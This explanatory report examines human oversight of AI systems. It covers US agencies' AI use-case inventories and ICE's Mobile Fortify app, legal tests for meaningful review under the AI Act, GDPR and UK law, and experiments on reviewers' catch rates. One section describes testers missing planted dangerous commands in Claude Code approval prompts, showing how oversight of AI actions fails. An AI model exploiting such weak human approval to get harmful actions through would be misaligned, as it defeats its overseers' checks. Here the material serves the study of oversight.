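For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the 3 April deadline and checked their updated inventories.

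| Agency | What it did or said | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | How well the safeguards work |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | No comment on the change |
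| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records management system | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring plan unfinished; independent review incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Gave no risk levels in its earlier inventory, so the change is hard to trace |
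| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond | Whether they had complied |

Some of the new labels may well be right. A general office assistant like Copilot is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but staff can build their own assistants with Copilot Studio, so the right label for it depends on what they build. The inventory shows the same change whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding a deadline, and a published reason would help readers tell which it was. The VA's four withdrawals could show the rule working as intended, if staff really stopped using tools that weren't ready.

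The Energy Department also reported one of the few waivers, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. This looks more like confusion than evasion. But agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop, so lack of time is a weak excuse.

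### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is the clearest example of a tool that went live before its safeguards were in place. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, uses this phone app to identify people. An officer photographs someone's face or identity document, or captures their fingerprints with the phone. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, whose systems compare it with government records. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, these records include passport and visa photos, and the officer receives possible matches with names and dates of birth.

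ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after Vought issued the memo. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* made this public in June, based on leaked emails. That November, EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) objected that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, ICE relied instead on a 2019 assessment of one of its databases. That assessment covered the biometric data of people ICE already knew, but an officer can point the app at anyone. The government keeps a record of every scan for fifteen years, even without a match.

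By January 2026, officers had been using the app for eight months. ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* that month listed the app as deployed and high-impact, with every safeguard "in progress": testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, appeals and user feedback. ICE had not identified the app's potential impacts and planned to do so during the impact assessment.

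Whether ICE had already broken the rules depends on which of the memo's deadlines applies. ICE could argue that it still had until April 2026 to document its safeguards. But the impact assessment was due before deployment, and ICE deployed the app after the memo came out. The second reading seems stronger, since an assessment done after deployment is too late to prevent it.

ICE and CBP also split responsibility for the app. ICE reported that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, because CBP owns them. According to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says It Could*, CBP claimed to have "sufficient monitoring protocols" while ICE was still developing its own. CBP describes its matching systems mainly in terms of airports and border crossings, and good results there would not guarantee good results from a phone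 on a dark street.

The April deadline passed without a public update from DHS, and FedScoop described the app as still in use. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a DHS document with plans to give the technology to local police. None of this establishes how often the app misidentifies people, because ICE's entry contains no error rate, and marking every safeguard as complete would not have supplied one.

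### Homeland Security's July 2026 revisions

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. It had now completed most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), though the article does not give ICE's new answers for Mobile Fortify. DHS also changed several labels.

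CBP removed the high-impact label from Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, an identity tool for travellers, without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set". OMB's form does not require safeguard information once a tool loses the high-impact label, but OMB's guidance did not require CBP to delete answers it had already given. DHS did explain why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which uses face recognition to detect visa fraud. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.

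ICE changed its licence-plate tool's status from deployed back to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". The exemption for pilots could apply if ICE really reduced the tool to a small trial, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did so or only changed the label while officers kept using the tool as before.

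Other changes made the record more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as not applicable. Bowman disagreed with that marking because he thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as pre-deployment. Bowman praised the detail in the new entry but noted that the public had learned of the tool's use a year late.

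DHS also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant for customer service staff, without explanation. OMB requires agencies to list a retired tool for one more year, so readers can't tell from the deletion whether staff stopped using it. ICE did list two high-impact tools as retired. One screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January. The other, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Because OMB's form has a field for a tool's expected benefits but not its actual ones, Wirtschafter could only guess that Hurricane Score hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

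## What makes human oversight real rather than nominal

A completed inventory field shows only that an agency claims to have a safeguard. An agency could claim human oversight for an officer who reads the cleaner's payslips before signing, or for one who clicks "approve" 400 times in a morning. The second officer provides nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but does not change outcomes when the tool is wrong. The two officers can look much the same from the outside, because even a good reviewer changes nothing when the tool is right.

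### Forms of oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight includes the ability to intervene, so someone who can only watch is just an observer. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define oversight. Sterz and colleagues exclude engineering decisions, while Gaube and colleagues include retraining the model. Article 14 of the AI Act covers only oversight while a system is in use.

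The usual labels for human oversight can be confusing, so it is safer to describe what the person does. A "human in the loop" approves each output, but "human on the loop" has at least two meanings. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses it for someone who monitors a system and can step in. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, uses it for someone who reviews actions the system has already taken.

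| Form | What the person does | Decisions it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Accepts or rejects it before it takes effect | Slow or rare decisions with serious effects | Too many files, too little time |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Watches the tool run and halts it or takes over | Fast decisions, such as when to brake | Attention drifts when little goes wrong |
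| Reviewing afterwards | Checks finished decisions, often a sample, and reverses bad ones | Very frequent decisions that are easy to undo | The harm comes first, and errors outside the sample stay hidden |
| Overseeing the whole programme | Looks for patterns and decides whether to change, restrict or drop the tool | All of them, alongside another form | Too slow to help the person in today's file |

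For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each output, even when there are many, and advises against relying on later review because the harm may be hard to reverse. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor confirms or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient fills the pump. This works because the doctor has time to review the dose, but there would be no time for approval if a car were about to hit something.

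Volume is harder to deal with than speed because an agency can always pretend to have enough staff. At twenty minutes per file, reviewing 100 fraud alerts a month takes the benefits agency about 33 hours. Reviewing all 2,000 open claims would take 667 hours, more than four full-time reviewers can work in a month. If the agency has only one reviewer, it would do better to admit that it is sampling and choose the sample well. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get an error corrected.

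When decisions are rare, reviewers have plenty of time for each file but may have forgotten what a mistake looks like. Short exercises with simulated problems can help them remember.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from that they work out four conditions a person needs to do it reliably.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The benefits agency's "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if the payment system had already stopped the cleaner's money overnight.

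Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The Boeing 737 MAX had automatic software (not AI) that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor failed. Pilots could cut power to the motor that the software controlled, and one Lion Air crew did so in October 2018 and landed safely. The next day another crew had the same fault on the same plane, did not cut the power, and crashed. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, and the second crew had never learned about it.

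The third condition is self-control. The person must be able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. She could have braked, and would have known to brake if she had been watching the road. US investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Sterz and colleagues note that some monitoring jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

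Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS says they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many notices went out without proper review. The staff's intentions came largely from their employer. A fraud officer whose bonus depends on the number of investigations would have a similar problem, even if he is kind to claimants.

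One bad working arrangement can undermine several conditions. Time pressure can leave a reviewer unable to understand a case and, in extreme cases, unable to override the output before it takes effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability can also backfire, because reviewers who must write a report whenever they override the tool may let wrong outputs through to avoid justifying themselves. An agency could reduce that temptation by asking for a short reason for approvals too.

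Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If the agency gives its senior officer sixty files a day and no time to read them, it can't fairly hold her responsible for the false alarms she signs. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

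The framework's weak point is the word "sufficient", which appears in the definitions of both causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, so two inspectors could agree on every fact about the benefits office and still disagree about whether its oversight is effective enough.

### How Article 14(4) compares

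Article 14(4) lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match these to their own conditions as follows.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without enough checking | Epistemic access and self-control |
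| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |

None of the five abilities in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions. A provider could enable all five and sell the system to an agency that pays its reviewers for each signature. The agency's staffing duties under Article 26 help with the other conditions, but they do not mention incentives either.

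Sterz and colleagues also found that the list covers the system's output but omits its input. An officer could interpret the cleaner's score of 91 perfectly and still not see that her three jobs explain it, because only the wage records show this.

Some requirements on the list are also harder to check than others. A stop button is easy to check for, but "properly understand" is open to many interpretations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An assessor using a checklist could confirm that the stop button exists, but not whether anyone would feel able to press it.

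### Meaningful and effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS separates them. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and that person is "empowered and positioned" to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The definitions overlap, since a better decision is itself an outcome. The distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes the quality of the review and "effective" describes its results.

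On that reading, oversight can be meaningful without being effective. Suppose the senior officer reads every page of the cleaner's file, but the agency's records list only one of the cleaner's three employers. The officer has done her job properly, and the cleaner still loses her rent money. The agency needs to fix its records, since more training for the officer would not prevent the error.

### When a signed decision still counts as automated

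Data-protection law deals more narrowly with whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign everything. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

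Uber's automated driver deactivations are an easy case to judge because no human reviewed them between 2018 and 2022, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million over the software, which suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, as Xinhua reported in *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed. In an earlier case over drivers it had accused of fraud, Uber pointed to human reviewers, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found their role little more than symbolic.

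The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and the score had only prepared for it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on the contract. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score almost always led to refusal. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had no good way to challenge the score, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

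Under the ruling, how heavily the agency relies on the score matters more than whether an officer signs the file. If the benefits agency investigates nearly everyone who scores above 90 and almost nobody below, the score could count as the decision even though a senior officer signs each file. But the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the agency can't be sure whether its own reliance qualifies.

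On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced the version of Article 22 it had kept after Brexit with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, including ways to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework. The new articles define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

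The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, explains what it counts as meaningful human involvement in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect it, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

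Only one of the four forms of oversight, approving each output, can therefore take a decision out of the UK rules on automation. An agency that reviews a well-chosen sample every week may have excellent oversight and still be making automated decisions. It should then provide the safeguards for automated decisions, not avoid them by calling all its decisions "reviewed". Many UK recruiters seem to have overstated their human review. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many organisations that claimed to have human review carried it out superficially or inconsistently.

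The ICO's guidance is not binding. In November 2026, the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code that courts will have to take into account will follow, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Three hard cases

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a program to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures it would pay for, and to flag any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting technology that sped up payments, and that it did not deny anyone care because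 patients had already had the treatment.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed only a few claims carefully. All 300,000 claims took 100 hours, and spending just two minutes on one claim in a hundred would have used up all of that time. Whatever authority the doctors had, the review was nominal because they could not have known much about the patients.

Cigna's better argument is that people had already made the decision when they wrote the list. The ICO accepts a similar argument for simple rules, such as a shop's computer rejecting a type of payment card that the owner has chosen not to take. But whether a patient needed a test can depend on facts that are not in the diagnosis code. And if the list did decide everything, the doctors' signatures only gave the impression that a doctor had looked at the case.

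The UK's 2020 exam grades are harder to classify, because many people were involved. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model (again, not AI) to adjust teachers' predicted grades. About 40% of A-level grades came out lower than predicted. Ofqual maintained that this was not automated decision-making, since teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers had predicted grades and ranked their students, but for large classes the model used the rankings and the school's past results instead of the predictions.

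Under the ICO's current draft, the teachers' contribution would look like input, which doesn't count, because they could not change a student's grade once the model had produced it. The exam boards' role is less clear, and would depend on whether anyone there could change an individual grade after looking at the student's work. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Ministers had that power all along, but they used it only after students had lost university places, when they abandoned the model's downgrades under public pressure four days after the A-level results came out.

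The third case is an invented reviewer at the benefits agency who reads every file, checks the payslips and always agrees with the program because it is always right. Her approval rate is 100%, the same as that of a colleague who never opens a file. She passes the ICO's test, which concerns how she reviews, and meets all four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Her agency could have more difficulty under SCHUFA, because a court that saw only the results might conclude that she draws strongly on the score. She would need notes showing how she reached her own view, and the ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved.

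An approval rate below 100% is also hard to interpret. Suppose the program flags 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50 of them. A perfect reviewer rejects those 50 flags and approves the other 95%. A reviewer who rejects 50 flags at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only two or three of the errors. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about whether officers were exercising their own judgement, but answering them requires some idea of how often the tool was wrong.

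Approval rates become informative when an agency knows the tool's error rate. If a program is wrong in one file out of 100 on average, there is about a 37% chance that a reviewer's first 100 files contain no errors, so approving all of them would not be unusual even for a perfect reviewer. The chance that 1,000 files contain no errors is about 0.004%, so a reviewer who has approved all 1,000 has almost certainly missed something.

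A quicker test is to give reviewers outputs the agency already knows are wrong. AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode for this. A benefits tool, for example, might propose an amount that plainly doesn't fit a family's income, which the official has to spot and correct. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a wrong decision.

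## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

In recent experiments, reviewers caught between about one in seven and two in three AI errors. The rates varied partly because the tasks differed, from approving software commands to reading knee scans, and partly because the researchers counted different things. A high catch rate means little unless we also know how many correct outputs the reviewer rejected.

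### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can approve a wrong output (a miss) or object to a right one. The second mistake is technically a "false alarm", but "needless objection" is clearer here because the benefits program also produces false alarms.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she objects when the evidence is the same). A fraud officer who learns to read payslips gains sensitivity. If her manager complains every time she rejects a flag, she becomes less willing to object, but her sensitivity doesn't change.

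Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. For a reviewer of AI outputs, H is the share of wrong outputs she objects to, and F is the share of right outputs she objects to:

- Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- Response bias, or criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(2%) is about −2.05. A reviewer who objects to half of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones therefore has a sensitivity of about 2.05 and a bias of about 1.03. The positive bias means she needs a lot of evidence before she objects. A colleague who objects to 5% of outputs at random has a sensitivity of zero, because H and F are equal.

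### How many errors a review removes

A reviewer who catches half of an AI tool's errors can reduce the total by much less than half if she also overturns correct outputs. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. The reviewer catches 250 of these, but if she also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 190 mistakes. That leaves 440 errors, a reduction of 12%.

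The same reviewer could add errors if the tool improved. If 2% of 10,000 outputs were wrong, she would catch 100 of the 200 errors but spoil 196 of the 9,800 correct outputs, leaving 296 errors instead of 200. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if the tool's error rate is above F ÷ (H + F), where H is the share of errors the reviewer catches and F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, that threshold is about 3.8%.

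She could also keep the same sensitivity and become more or less suspicious. The table shows what would happen to the original 500 errors.

| Reviewer (all with d′ of 2.05) | AI errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 11.3% | About 1,170 (100 missed, 1,070 added) |
| As above | 50% | 2% | 440 (250 missed, 190 added) |
| Trusting | 30% | 0.5% | About 400 (350 missed, 50 added) |

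The trusting reviewer leaves the fewest errors in total, although she misses 70% of the tool's mistakes. The tool produces nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, so a slightly more suspicious reviewer makes many more needless objections. But this total counts a miss and a needless objection as equally bad. At the benefits agency, the cleaner could lose her flat because of a miss, while a needless objection might let a real fraudster go on claiming for another month. If a miss is at least about six times as bad as a needless objection, the suspicious reviewer does the least harm of the three. An agency can't tell which reviewer it wants until it has compared the harm from the two kinds of error, and few agencies seem to have written down such a comparison.

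A tool can also change people's response bias without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no help. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, two of them with extra information or tools. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence than the control group to say the theme was present (their response criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34). The fifth group needed about as much evidence as the control group.

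In a fraud office, the equivalent would be officers finding fraud on thinner evidence while the accuracy figures looked the same. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive but just as biased. They were members of the public doing word puzzles for about half an hour, so experienced fraud officers might behave differently.

### Two reliance rates

Signal detection treats the reviewer's final decision as a verdict on the output. If the reviewer has also recorded an answer of her own before seeing the tool's, researchers can measure how the advice affected her. They use two rates:

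- **Adopting correct advice:** of the cases in which the person was wrong and the tool was right, the share in which she switched to the tool's answer.
- **Keeping a correct answer:** of the cases in which the person was right and the tool was wrong, the share in which she stuck to her own answer.

Ideally, both rates would be 100%. Someone who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The rates exclude cases in which the person and the tool were both right at the start, because including them would raise everyone's scores. Most workplaces can't calculate the rates, because they depend on what the person thought before seeing the tool's output. The senior officer at the benefits agency, for example, sees the score of 91 before she forms a view of the cleaner's claim.

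### Doctors with an AI assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with CORA, an assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

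Physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were initially wrong, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

Within the second figure, results differed greatly by whether physicians thought any of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none did, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 17% to 53%, but the gap is too wide to dismiss as chance. However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who were already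 unsure of themselves may have been more likely to see support in a source.

Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It was therefore reasonable for the physicians to trust well-supported answers, but that trust also made CORA's remaining errors hard to catch.

Clinicians who read knee scans did rather better. Forty of them, from 20 hospitals, used MRI scans and medical histories to check the same 200 patients twice for a torn ligament, once with an AI's help and once without. The two rounds were in random order, two weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it.

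The published breakdown of these 8,000 pairs of readings implies that the AI was wrong in about 9% of cases and that the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds of those. They rejected a correct AI diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Overall, their review removed well over half of the errors, leaving 3.6% of cases wrong. They adopted the AI's diagnosis about 97% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong, and kept their own about 76% of the time when the reverse was true.

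In 132 cases, clinicians who had been right on their own followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis. These cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes in the AI-assisted round. A few may be ordinary inconsistency between readings on different days, because clinicians also occasionally went from right to wrong when the AI was right. Sports medicine specialists followed the AI into error about 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times for clinicians without that training. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, which suggests that asking reviewers is not a good way to find out whether they rely too much on a tool.

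### Hiring and lending decisions

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting advice too often and for the wrong reasons. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which players could repay a loan or keep the money, then trained AI models to predict the results from personal details. A "generic" version used details including gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

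Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

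Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference and those advised by the generic AI tended to favour men, so the advice influenced decisions even though participants often overruled it. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

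Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same research centre, put it more strongly, writing that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The overseers rejected fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice, so most of their objections had nothing to do with the discrimination that oversight is supposed to prevent. An inspector who saw only the agreement rate might miss this and be impressed by the reviewers' independence.

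The participants' incentives probably contributed. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and nobody lost money by discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

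Hiring staff may not always ignore an AI tool's advice. In a laboratory study at the University of Washington, people's choices of job candidates mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Both results could hold if people follow a tool in some settings and ignore it in others, so an employer can't assume either without measuring.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

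Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can write and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

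Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default, and reported that the check had blocked far more of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in making manual approval look bad. Still, the true catch rate would have to be several times the reported one for the prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity or response bias. The testers may have been unable to recognise dangerous commands, or they may have been able to but stopped reading. Training might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

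### Laboratory results and ordinary work

Nearly all of these figures come from experiments, and the 97% approval rate is the exception.

| Evidence | Setting | How common errors were | How it differs from ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Test with exam-style questions | About one answer in eight | No patients, and physicians committed to an answer before seeing the advice |
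| Knee scans | Test with real patients' records | About 9% of cases | One diagnosis to look for, and no responsibility for treatment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Online experiment with professionals | Built into one version of the AI | Small sums of money, and applicants described by six characteristics |
| Anthropic's paid testers | Test environment | One planted command per session | Somebody else's code |
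| Anthropic's approval rate | Real use | Unknown | Ordinary work, but with no count of harmful commands that users approved |

It is hard to say whether experiments make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Participants know that someone is watching and usually see more errors than they would at work, both of which should keep them alert. But they may take less care when no patient or claimant can be harmed. Better evidence is scarce partly because employers rarely share it. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the University of Washington study, told HRD that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

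### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal workload, trained readers missed it 30% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport screeners and drivers among those prone to the effect, which it describes as stubborn.

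People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their response bias changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. As far as the data could show, professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

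The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that they had correctly found nothing, which presumably led them to expect nothing. Many reviewers at work never learn whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem for them.

Reviewers can reasonably become less suspicious when errors are rare because, as the three reviewers with equal sensitivity showed, the trusting one leaves the fewest mistakes in total. But this lower suspicion becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a needless objection, as in cancer screening and arguably in stopping someone's benefits.

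Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a tool gets better. Suppose they missed AI errors at the same rates as the volunteers missed targets, which is a big assumption because checking a claim file is not much like searching an image. In 10,000 cases, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time would make 1,000 errors, and reviewers would miss 160. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would make 100 errors, and reviewers would miss 30. The better tool is still much safer, but an agency that expected its reviewers to keep missing only 16% of errors would have predicted 16 missed errors instead of 30.

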